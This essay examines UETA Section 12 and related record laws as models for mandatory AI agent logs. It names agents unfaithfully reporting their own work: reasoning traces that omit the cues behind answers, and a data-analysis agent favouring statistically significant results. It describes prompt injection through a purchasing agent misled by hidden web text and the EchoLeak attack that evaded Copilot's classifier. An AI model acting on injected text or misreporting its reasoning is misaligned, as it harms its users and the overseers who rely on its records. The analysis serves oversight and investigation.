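# Section 12 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as a model for mandatory AI agent logs

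## What an AI agent's log contains and what an investigator needs from it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment system. If asked for printer paper, a chatbot would give advice, but an agent can look up prices, fill in an order form and pay. An agent's activity log records its inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results, with times and identifiers. If an agent pays the wrong supplier or emails a confidential file to a stranger while nobody is watching, the log may be the only account of what happened.

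A retention duty is a legal obligation to keep specified records for a specified time. Tax, banking and securities laws have long imposed such duties. Section 12 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for US states, sets out when an electronic record satisfies one. A similar duty for agent logs would help investigators only to the extent that the logs contain the information investigators need.

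### How a run leaves records

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A person types an instruction. The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and the tools, adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the resulting text (the prompt) to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request to use one tool with stated arguments. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

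In Bolin's example, the model generates a request to run a command that prints a file. One entry contains the tool's name, the exact command, the working folder and an identifier. A second entry, with the same identifier, contains the command's output.

Suppose an employee tells a firm's purchasing agent to reorder 100 parts. The agent opens a supplier's web page that contains instructions hidden from human readers, which security researchers call a prompt injection. It then orders 1,000 parts. Every step could leave a record: the employee's message, the prompt, the call that fetched the page, the text that came back, the call that placed the order, and the supplier's confirmation.

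Those records may be stored in different places. The firm is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an agent to use. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product, and it may run the model on its own servers while the harness runs on the firm's. The supplier has its own order system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for activity logs, points out that a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool operator's log is better for understanding the effects of the tool itself. Whoever stores a record, for itself or for someone else, is its custodian.

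How much survives depends on the product. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, put it through a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies. The most informative file was the session transcript, which has one entry per line and holds the user's messages, the model's replies and each tool call with its result. Separate runtime logs also record when each tool call starts and ends. A call that appears in these logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. But OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives on the third day probably can't make this comparison.

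Other information is never saved to disk. OpenClaw does not store the full text the model was given when it chose an action, and the memory and configuration files that went into that text may have changed since. The harness can save only as much of the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, as the provider sends. For current flagship models, Gruber and Hilgert found that this is a summary and an encrypted block. Codex receives its reasoning in the same two forms, according to Bolin. It also replaces its history with a shorter substitute once the history passes a set length, and part of the substitute is encrypted too. If the purchasing agent had worked for hours before it placed the order, the last prompt in its log might no longer contain the supplier's page in readable form.

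### Integrity, completeness and occurrence

A log can have every field an investigator would want and still mislead. Auditors of company accounts face the same problem, and two of their terms also apply to logs. *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lists "existence or occurrence" and "completeness" among the assertions managers make when they present accounts.

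Occurrence means that every event in the record happened. If the purchasing agent's log shows that a manager approved the order at 10:02, a manager did approve it. Completeness means that the record holds every event of the stated kind. If the agent placed two orders, the log shows both. Integrity means that the record has not changed since it was written, so nobody has changed 1,000 to 100.

Software can protect integrity fairly easily, which is perhaps why it gets most of the attention. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a constructed case to show that integrity guarantees little about the other two. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. Its log carries a digital signature and a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits show. Both pass verification. The log records three external emails with attachments, but the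 firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, records four. The agent's log cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

The gateway in this case is outside the harness and keeps a second record of the same actions. Without a second record, a reader has only the harness's record to go on. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation experimentally.

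In Zhao's case, the log also shows that someone clicked a confirmation for one email in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and attachment, so the click proves little. Zhao proposes tying each approval to the arguments of the action. In the purchasing case, a logged "yes" to "Place the order?" is weak evidence of authority unless the record also includes the quantity the manager approved.

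### Reconstructing a run and running it again

Reconstruction means using records to establish, after an incident, what the agent did, in what order, on whose authority and why. Rerunning the same model version with the same instruction and settings may not be a fair test of what the agent did, although it would be for most ordinary software.

Rerunning a request is a poor way to find out what a language model originally wrote. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero, so the model should always have picked the most likely option. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which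 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. A busy server groups more requests together, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly. When the researchers switched to software that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the best version of the fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 without it. Only whoever runs the servers can turn this fix on.

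It is harmless for a model to word the same birthplace in two ways, but in an agent, a small early difference can change the next step. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could control, and OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) sensibly treats the model's output as the one input that nobody can regenerate, and records it for later playback. The outside world can still respond differently during a replay. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded runs by coding agents replayed exactly, and the rest contained commands whose output changes every time, such as those that generate random tokens. Those runs were software-repair tasks from a standard benchmark. Runs by a purchasing agent that depends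 on a live website and a supplier's stock would presumably be harder to replay exactly.

Running an agent again is still useful as an experiment. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reset data-analysis agents and replay them on many subsamples of the same data to measure how far an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. One model chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was statistically significant, despite its explicit attempts to limit its own search. An investigator could run the purchasing agent fifty times with the hidden text in the page and fifty times without, and count the orders for 1,000 in each set. A large gap would be good evidence that the text can cause such an order. It would not establish what happened on the day, and the experiment is possible only if someone kept the page's text and the right model version.

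### Causes of an incident and the evidence for them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what investigators need. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

System factors come from how developers built the agent: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (roughly, the harness). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues say this label describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. One incident can involve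 all three. The purchasing agent may have had a harness with no filter for planted instructions, read a page that contained some, and treated them as coming from the firm.

They then match the causes to evidence, which also comes in three kinds: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table condenses their list and applies it to the purchasing case.

| Evidence | Causes it helps to identify | In the purchasing case |
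|---|---|---|
| Log: user's prompt | Contextual | Whether the employee typed 100 |
| Log: external information | Contextual | The page's text, including the hidden part |
| Log: scaffolding components | System | Whether a filter examined the page, and its result |
| Log: model's responses and actions | All three | The order call, with its quantity |
| Log: reasoning trace | All three | Any mention of the page's instructions |
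| Log: times and identifiers | All three | Whether the agent read the page before it ordered |
| System: documentation and change logs | System | Whether a recent update altered the filter |
| System: exact version and settings; access to the model | All three, mainly for re-running | What an investigator would need to repeat the run |
| Tools: state and errors | Contextual | The shopping basket before and after the order |

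The high rating for reasoning traces looks too generous. Ezell and colleagues themselves concede that a trace does not always match the reasoning behind an action, and Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations, some by providers, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. A trace that mentions the hidden text is a valuable lead, but an investigator can conclude very little from one that omits it.

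An activity log also does not cover everything about the tools an agent uses. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent whose log consists of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They therefore want developers to keep details of the tool's state, and of how the agent got access to it, alongside the log.

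They advise keeping complete inputs and outputs, for the model and the other components, for a default period, and extending that period if an investigation begins. Agents that handle money or users' accounts would warrant longer storage from the start. Incident reports would include redacted versions of these records. All of this is currently voluntary, and they acknowledge that companies unsure of their liability have a reason to document less.

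### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues test the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, security researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

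*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and bypassed its removal of links. Outsiders know less about what happened inside Copilot. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that its defences had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not how those defences worked. They also could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first fault calls for better separation of trusted and untrusted text, which might do nothing for the second. To find out which had happened, they would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and reasoning traces, and the change logs for the defences and the patch.

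The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. That may well be right, but readers without access to Copilot's logs could not check it.

### What would explain the order for 1,000 parts

The hidden text is only one possible explanation of the purchasing agent's order, and an investigator would have to rule out the others. The employee may have typed 1,000 by mistake, which the investigator could check in the original message. The supplier may sell the part in packs of ten, in which case the order call would show 100 and the confirmation 1,000 pieces. A fault in the harness may have changed the number between the model's output and the request sent to the supplier, and the investigator would need both records to detect it. Somebody else may have used the firm's account, in which case the supplier's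 system would contain an order that is missing from the agent's log.

If the page caused the problem, the decisive record is its text as the agent received it. The supplier, or whoever tampered with the supplier's site, can remove the hidden instructions within minutes, so an investigator who visited the page the next morning would not find them. If the log recorded only the page's address and when the agent opened it, the firm could not prove its suspicion. The investigator would also need the firm's spending limit, any approval with the quantity attached, and the versions of the model and harness in use that day.

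A law that required firms to keep such records would have to settle five things:

1. What must the log contain? A rule that covers tool calls but not the text the tools returned would miss the hidden instructions.
2. How faithful must the record be, and who could show that it is? Integrity, completeness and occurrence are separate demands, and a signed log meets only the first.
3. How long must it last? Nearly five months passed between Aim Labs' report to Microsoft and the public disclosure of EchoLeak, and providers' ordinary storage periods can be much shorter than that.
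4. Who holds it? The deployer, the provider and the operator of a tool each have part of the record, and any of them may be at fault.
5. Who may read it? The same log that explains an order can contain customers' personal details, trade secrets and employees' private messages.

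## Section 12 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Section 12 sets a general rule for two of those five points: how faithful a stored record must be, and who may hold it. It is short, nearly every US state has enacted it, and it covers many kinds of electronic records, so it is an obvious starting point for a law on agent logs. But its drafters were thinking mainly of cancelled cheques, contracts and purchase orders, which limits how much of it applies to agent logs.

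The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model law, with official comments, from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The commissioners recommend such laws to state legislatures, which can enact them with or without changes. Wittie and Winn, who had both been observers to the drafting committee, reported in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA* (2000) that 18 states had enacted UETA by June 2000. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, puts the count at 49 states and the District of Columbia.

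### A standard without a duty

Section 12(a) begins "If a law requires that a record be retained" and then sets out when an electronic record will satisfy that law. The section does not itself require anyone to keep records, so another statute or regulation has to create the duty, name the records and fix the period. If none does, a firm can delete its agent's log immediately without breaching Section 12.

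Many other laws create such duties. David (2010), in *Laws Imposing Preservation Obligations*, a memorandum for a federal court-rules subcommittee, found more than 5,000 references to record keeping in the Code of Federal Regulations alone. All 50 states also have record-keeping statutes, and some cities have their own rules, such as those for taxi drivers in Berkeley, California.

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, is a typical case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative enforcement; record retention* requires a bank to keep "evidence of compliance" for at least two years, and for longer once it has notice of an investigation or of certain lawsuits. This evidence must show that the bank did what the regulation requires, such as sending a disclosure on time. The bank does not have to log everything its software did, and storing the evidence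 electronically does not change that.

The commissioners wrote Section 12 to remove an obstacle to electronic commerce. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had identified more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques, and a bank cannot move to electronic processing if its customers must store the paper. Section 12 lets customers keep an image instead. It made record-keeping cheaper for people who already had to do it, and the drafters had little reason to ask whether the original records were any good.

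### The seven subsections

Subsection (a) sets two conditions. The electronic record must accurately reflect the information in the original record "after it was first generated in its final form", and it must remain "accessible for later reference". The commissioners explain the origin of each condition in their comments.

Section 12's accuracy requirement comes from the Uniform and Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the cited rule, a computer printout counts as an original if it accurately reflects the stored data, whether or not the data are correct. Section 12 works the same way. The comments add that the idea of an "original" makes little sense for a file that moves between memory, hard drive and disc, so the concern is the integrity of the information.

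The commissioners required records to remain accessible because they feared that the technology storing them would become obsolete. Many retention periods run for five to ten years, and the commissioners expected a company to go through one or more generations of equipment in that time. In their example, someone who had stored records on a memory typewriter of the early 1980s would have had to convert them accurately for a personal computer before the typewriter became unusable. They also warned that floppy discs decay faster than hard drives.

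The most useful comment for agent logs is about how much to keep. According to the commissioners, what someone must retain depends on why they need the information. Keeping the substance of an email is enough unless its route also matters, in which case they must keep the addressing data too. The commissioners still advise keeping all of it, because nobody knows in advance what will be relevant. This is good advice for anyone who runs an agent, but a firm can ignore it and still comply with subsection (a).

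Subsection (b) exempts information whose "sole purpose" is to enable someone to send, communicate or receive the record. Subsection (c) allows a person to meet the standard "by using the services of another person" if the stored record still satisfies (a). It sets no qualifications for the other person. Subsection (d) extends the standard to laws that require an original, and (e) extends it to laws that require people to keep cheques.

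Under subsection (f), an electronic record that satisfies (a) also satisfies a law that requires records for "evidentiary, audit, or like purposes", unless a later law specifically prohibits electronic records for that purpose. Suppose a state legislature required firms to keep agent logs for audit but set no standard for their quality. Where UETA applied, a firm would fully comply if its logs met the test in (a), which requires that they accurately reflect the record as first generated in its final form and remain accessible.

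Under subsection (g), state agencies can specify additional requirements for records within their jurisdiction. According to the comments, agencies should specifically identify the types of record and the requirements. A state insurance or banking regulator could therefore require agent logs to include certain content or to be tamper-evident, without any change to UETA.

Some states have changed the model text. West Virginia Code's *Retention of electronic records; originals* follows it almost word for word. New Hampshire Statutes' *Retention of Electronic Records; Originals* adds that the record must be capable of accurate reproduction. California Civil Code's *Section 1633.12* (2023) tests accuracy against the record "at the time" it was first generated in final form, where the model text uses "after". California's wording fixes a moment for the comparison, which would matter for a log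 that keeps growing.

### Neighbouring laws with stricter wording

The commissioners drew Section 12 from a United Nations text, the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, but omitted parts of it. The UN's trade law commission adopted the model law in 1996 and later published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 1999). Article 10 has conditions on accuracy and access much like UETA's. It also requires the keeper to retain any information that identifies where a message came from, where it went, and when it was sent or received. According to the guide, this is a higher standard than most national laws set for paper. The requirement covers only information that came with the message, so the keeper doesn't have to create any.

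*Admissibility of Electronic Records*, a 1997 provision in the Maine Revised Statutes, appears to follow the UN text. It also has three conditions, an exception for transmission data and permission to use another person's services. UETA lacks the condition covering origin, destination and time. This is a serious loss for an agent log, because an investigator needs that information to put tool calls in order and match them with a supplier's records.

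The federal counterpart to UETA is the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Like UETA's section 12, its section 101(d) sets a standard for meeting record-keeping duties that other laws create. The record must remain accessible to everyone legally entitled to see it, for the whole period the other law requires, in a form that can be accurately reproduced. UETA's phrase "accessible for later reference" doesn't specify who may refer to the record or for how long. E-SIGN lacks UETA's "final form" wording and its clause on using another person's services. The U.S. Code lets a state's UETA displace these rules "with respect to State law", so a federal duty such as Regulation E's presumably stays under E-SIGN.

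E-SIGN also limits what regulators can add. Agencies can set performance standards for the accuracy, integrity and accessibility of the records that people must keep. They can require a particular technology only if the requirement serves an important governmental objective and is substantially related to it, and the provision allowing this does not authorize them to require a particular type of software or hardware. An agency could require that any later edit to a log be detectable, but it would need a stronger justification to require a hash chain. Wittie and Winn point out that neither E-SIGN nor UETA requires technology that verifies a record's integrity.

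Section 16 of UETA, which covers electronic versions of promissory notes and of documents of title such as warehouse receipts, is much stricter than Section 12. Whoever controls a note can claim the money, so if two copies were indistinguishable, two people could claim the same payment. The section's detailed test therefore calls for a single authoritative copy that nobody can alter, apart from permitted changes. Every other copy must be recognisable as a copy, and every revision as authorised or unauthorised. The commissioners thought a third-party registry was probably the most effective way to achieve this, and pointed to an existing one for cotton warehouse receipts. A log does not need to be unique, but a rule that makes unauthorised revisions recognisable would suit it well.

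The same body of commissioners also wrote the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act of 2011, which includes a duty to preserve and other obligations absent from Section 12. The act applies to states that publish their statutes and other legal texts electronically as the official version. The official publisher must give readers a way to check that the text they received is unaltered. It must also preserve the text, back it up, keep it usable and make it permanently available to the public.

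| Provision | Creates a duty to keep records? | Test of faithfulness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA Section 12 | No | Reflects the record after it first reached final form | "For later reference" |
| E-SIGN 101(d) | No | Reflects the contract or other record | Everyone legally entitled, for the required period, in reproducible form |
| UNCITRAL Article 10 | No | Same format, or one that demonstrably represents the information accurately; origin, destination and time where available | Usable for later reference |
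| UETA Section 16 | No; sets conditions for control of a note | One authoritative copy, with recognisable revisions | Reasonable proof of control for the debtor, on request |
| Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act | Yes, for official publishers | Readers can check that the text is unaltered | The public, permanently |

### Which agent actions UETA covers

UETA applies only to electronic records and signatures that relate to a "transaction", which it defines as actions between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. It does not cover purely unilateral acts, but the commissioners note that internal auditing and accounting records count if they relate to a transaction. The purchasing agent's log would probably qualify, because the agent was dealing with a supplier. If the same agent deleted three years of engineering drawings while tidying the firm's shared drive,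 UETA would probably not apply, because there would be no second party. A logging duty designed for incident investigation would need a broader scope, since an agent can do great damage without transacting with anyone.

Within its scope, UETA settles some questions about agents that people still treat as new. An "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate or respond to an action without review by an individual. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to construe the definition accordingly. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions.

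Section 9 attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent. One of their examples is a computer that issues a purchase order when stock falls to a set level. The firm in the purchasing case therefore could not disown the order for 1,000 parts simply because a machine had placed it.

Lawyers who apply these provisions to AI agents have mostly written about whether the user is bound. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably enter into binding transactions for their users. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) concludes that E-SIGN's similar definition is broad enough to cover modern agents, and predicts that companies will have to monitor and explain what their agents do. Proskauer analyzes purchases that go wrong, such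 as when an agent misreads a request for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and orders 101 two-packs.

Such disputes depend on evidence that Section 12 was not written to secure. UETA's comments include a case very close to the purchasing example. A buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's information system changes the order to 1,000 on the way to the seller. The drafters call this a "change"; if the buyer had typed 1,000 by mistake, it would be an "error". Section 10 leaves many such cases to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. It can let an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but that would not help a firm whose own agent went wrong. To argue mistake, or to blame the supplier for the hidden text, the firm would have to show why its agent ordered 1,000.

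The comments on Section 14 trace the intention behind an automated contract to the "programing and use of the machine". But, as Proskauer points out, one company programs an AI agent and another person uses it, and their interests may differ. A developer could, for example, build an agent to favour a partner's shop over a cheaper one. The user's instructions would not reveal this, though the developer's standing instructions might, and the provider may hold those.

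New York is the only state that has not adopted the UETA. It has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act, which, according to Proskauer, gives electronic records the same force as records produced by other means. The act does not mention electronic agents. A New York appellate court has treated E-SIGN's rule on electronic contracts as part of state law, so a firm there would probably look to E-SIGN for a retention standard as well.

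### Admissible, but not yet proved

Section 13 only prevents a court from excluding a record "solely because it is in electronic form". According to the commissioners, a party must still lay the necessary foundation, meaning enough evidence for the court to accept that the record is what the party claims. A firm can comply with Section 12 for six years and still fail to get its log admitted, or get it admitted and find that the judge or jury doesn't believe it.

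Two Federal Rules of Evidence are the main ones governing whether courts admit machine records. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 803(6) admits business records that would otherwise be excluded as hearsay, unless the opponent shows that their source or how they were prepared makes them untrustworthy. Both rules let an opponent question how a log was produced, an issue that does not arise under Section 12.

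It is still unclear how courts will handle agent logs. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial for litigation professionals, described the first order directly testing the authentication of an agent log as still to come, and a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, as unsettled. One of its propositions for debate is that output without a recorded model version is unauthenticated. That overstates current law, but a party that cannot name the version will find it hard to show that "the system" produces accurate results.

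### The order for 1,000 parts under Section 12

Suppose a state passed a law requiring firms to keep "a record of each purchase made by an AI agent" for four years. A firm saves the supplier's confirmation, which lists 1,000 parts, the price and the date. This satisfies subsection (a) because the file is accurate and anyone in the accounts department can open it. But an investigator could not learn from it that the employee had requested 100 parts or that the supplier's page contained hidden text.

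A regulator might cite the comment about purpose and argue that a law meant to explain agents' purchases must cover the material that led to them. The firm would answer that subsection (a) concerns "the information in the record", and that the web page was never in the purchase record. The firm seems to have the better argument, because Section 12 sets the standard for a copy's quality. A legislature that wants the page's text kept has to require it explicitly.

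Suppose the law did require a log of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Subsection (b) would then leave doubt about whether the firm had to keep some of the information. Some of what a harness stores exists only to move data, such as connection settings, and a firm could safely discard these. But the identifier that the supplier's server attaches to each request may serve a purely technical purpose when the server creates it, and months later could be the only way to match a line in the firm's log with a line in the supplier's. The commissioners observe that nobody can know whether particular information is relevant until someone needs it. A log law could avoid the dispute by expressly requiring times and identifiers, as Article 10 does for messages.

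The encrypted reasoning that some providers return is a harder case. The firm cannot read these blocks, but its harness keeps them to send back with later requests. A firm that wanted to delete them could plausibly argue that it had held them for the sole purpose of communication. But an investigator might be able to read them with the provider's cooperation.

Subsection (c) would let the firm leave the whole log with the agent's provider, a storage company or anyone else. If the provider deleted it after 30 days, the firm would fail to meet the four-year requirement, because (c) applies only while the record satisfies (a). UNCITRAL likewise says explicitly in its guide that a person with a duty to retain information cannot escape it because someone else's system failed to keep the data. The guide's stated reason is to discourage "bad practice or wilful misconduct".

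Subsection (c) also does not require the custodian to be independent of the firm or of the events in the log. The provider whose faulty filter let the hidden text through could therefore be the only holder of the evidence against it. The custodian need not promise a regulator access, tell anyone before it deletes records, or plan for its own bankruptcy. The US broker-dealer rule, SEC Rule 17a-4, fills several of these gaps for securities records.

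Docusign (2026), in a paper for the state officials who run company registries, recommends independent custody of agent records, which Section 12 does not require. It proposes an audit trail of an agent's inputs, outputs and human decisions, held in "external, independently validated custody" with its own retention schedule. Its example is a business owner who finds that an AI agent has replaced her company's officers in the state register without her approval. Docusign sells electronic agreement management and would presumably like to sell such a service, but it is still sensible to ask that a custodian be independent.

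### "Final form" and "accessible" for an agent's log

A signed contract has an obvious final form, but the purchasing agent's log grows with every step, and the harness may later shorten, merge or delete parts of it. The log might count as final at any of at least three moments: when the harness writes each entry, when the run ends, or when the harness finishes these edits.

The choice matters because only the final version gets protection. UNCITRAL used the phrase "final form" first, in its article on originals, and its guide explains that the rule does not require assurance of the integrity of earlier drafts. If the log becomes final only after clean-up, everything the clean-up removed was a draft. That would include OpenClaw's short-lived runtime logs and the full history that Codex condenses, which may contain the supplier's hidden text. The firm could then keep an exact copy of only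 what remained.

The better reading is that each entry becomes final when the harness writes it. This fits a log's purpose of recording events as they happen, and California's "at the time" wording arguably supports it. But some harnesses write an entry when a tool call starts and update it when the result arrives, so either version could count as final. A statute could settle this by treating each entry as final when first written and any later change as a new entry.

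The requirement that a record remain "accessible" raises a different problem once the provider has retired the model. The log's text is still readable without the model, so subsection (a) is satisfied, but the firm can no longer run the agent again with and without the hidden text. A duty to keep a log does not imply a duty to keep the model. However, UETA defines "information" broadly enough to include computer programs and software, so a legislature could require a provider to retain a model as a record in its own right.

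Encrypted reasoning is a bigger problem because UETA defines a record as information that is "retrievable in perceivable form". A firm can hardly retrieve a block in that form if only the provider can decrypt it, and nobody can if the provider discards the key. The firm could store the file for four years and still be unable to read it. A log may also identify the model only as "the latest version", and two years later a reader may be unable to find out which version that was.

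### A faithful copy of a false record

The main difficulty would remain even if a legislature clarified all of this wording. Section 12 requires a stored copy to accurately reflect the record as first generated in its final form, but it does not require that record to describe events accurately. Suppose a bug in the harness caused it to log "approved by manager" whenever an order exceeded the spending limit. An exact copy of that false entry would still meet the accuracy requirement.

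Section 12 also does little to ensure that a log is complete. A log of one request in 100 can satisfy it, because the other 99 were never in the record. A model essay that ComplexDiscovery published and then cross-examined lists such choices, which engineers make long before any dispute: whether to log a tool call with its arguments and result or only the fact of the call, whether to store a prompt or just a fingerprint of it, and whether to log every request or one in 100. The essay's charge that operators are drafting their own defence does not hold up under the cross-examination. Its narrower argument does, which is that someone designed the log and an opponent should be able to examine the design.

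UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce and its guide come a little closer to addressing the problem. In discussing originals, the guide mentions "systematic recording" and assurance that the information was recorded without gaps. Article 9 of the Model Law requires anyone weighing a data message as evidence to consider how reliably it was generated and stored. Section 12 includes neither passage.

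The omission is understandable for the documents the commissioners had in mind. A cheque is itself the instruction to pay, rather than a report of one, and the same is true of a promissory note, a contract and the official text of a statute. A faithful copy of such a document is enough, because there is no separate event for the document to misdescribe. Part of an agent's log is similar. The order message that the agent sent to the supplier is the act that may bind the firm, provided that the log captured the message as it was sent. But the entries an investigator most needs are often reports, such as that a filter examined the page, that a manager clicked "yes", or that a tool returned a certain text. If a report was wrong when it was logged, a faithful copy of it will be wrong too.

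Commerce has another protection. UETA defines a transaction as involving at least two persons, and the other one usually keeps records too. If the firm's log shows an order for 100 and the supplier's system shows 1,000, the mismatch will come to light by the time the invoice arrives. The supplier can provide this check because it keeps its own record of the order outside the harness. But under Section 15, an electronic acknowledgment proves only that a record arrived, and does not by itself prove that its content matched what the sender sent. When an agent works entirely inside the firm's own systems, there may be no outside party with a record to compare.

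## The US broker-dealer record rule, SEC Rule 17a-4

US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, work under a much stricter record law than Section 12. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep specified records for fixed periods and to store them so that an examiner can recover the original of any record that someone later changed. Section 12(c) lets a firm use an outside record keeper, while the SEC's rule sets conditions for using one.

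Rule 17a-4 dates from 1948. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The SEC rewrote the rule's provisions on electronic storage in 2022 and explained why in *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022).

### Named records and fixed periods

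The eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a companion rule, lists records that a broker-dealer must create. One is the blotter, an itemised daily record of securities bought and sold and of cash paid and received. Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep blotters and some other core records for at least six years. They must keep a longer list of records, including bank statements, written agreements and business communications, for at least three years. For the first two years, all of these must be in an "easily accessible place".

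Some of the listed records would help explain what an AI agent did. The three-year list includes powers of attorney and other evidence of discretion over an account, which can help show on whose authority a trade was made. It also includes any approval of an outgoing communication. Firms must keep their compliance and supervision manuals, with every revision, until three years after they stop using them. An agent's standing instructions serve a similar purpose, but they probably do not count as a manual because the rule refers to supervision of "each natural person associated with" the firm.

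Under one provision, firms must keep for 18 months the reports they produce to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts, or produce them again on request. If a firm has changed its system and can no longer reproduce a report in the original format, it must run the report on the current system and explain each change. If it cannot reproduce the report at all, it must supply the parameters it used. These are reasonable substitutes for the original report when an ordinary program produced it, because the output depends only on the data and the parameters. But a language model can answer identical requests differently, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, so a rule for agents would have to require the original output.

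### Write-once storage and the audit trail

The SEC first allowed electronic storage under this rule in 1997, but required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The industry calls this WORM, for "write once, read many". The SEC had optical discs in mind, but it later accepted software that blocks any change until the retention period ends.

Broker-dealers disliked the requirement. Their business systems changed with every transaction, so they ran a second system of static snapshots purely to satisfy the rule. Even SEC examiners usually asked for records from the business system, because these were easier to retrieve. Examiners would turn to the write-once copy for its intended purpose, checking a record they suspected someone had altered.

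In 2017 a group of trade associations asked the SEC to require only "appropriate systems and controls" for keeping records authentic and reliable, as the regulator of futures markets had done. The SEC refused, reasoning that such a standard describes a system's design, whereas the outcome of write-once storage can be tested. In 2022 it added an alternative whose outcome can also be tested. A firm can now keep its records in the business system if that system maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which the firm can recreate the original.

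Suppose a broker-dealer buys 100 shares for a customer on Monday, but that day's finished blotter shows 1,000. A clerk corrects it at 9:15 on Tuesday.

| | Write-once storage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's stored entry after the correction | Still 1,000 | 100 |
| The correction | A separate, later record showing 100 | A change to the entry itself |
| How an examiner finds the original figure | Opens Monday's entry | Uses the trail, which shows 1,000 becoming 100 at 9:15 on Tuesday |
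| How an examiner finds out who made the correction | From a separate audit system, which the rule requires for inputs and changes | From the clerk's identifier in the trail |

Under Section 12, the firm could argue that the corrected blotter was the final form and keep no trace of the 1,000.

If the clerk had spotted the mistake on Monday afternoon, Rule 17a-4 would probably not require a record of it either. The SEC's draft had called for a trail that could recreate "interim iterations" of a record. Commenters asked when the trail had to begin, and the SEC deleted the phrase, explaining that a blotter may update all day but the requirement applies only to the finished daily record. This makes sense for a blotter, which is meant to record what the firm bought and sold. An agent's log also has to show the order of events, so a law that borrowed the audit-trail test would have to make each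 tool call and each result a required record in its own right.

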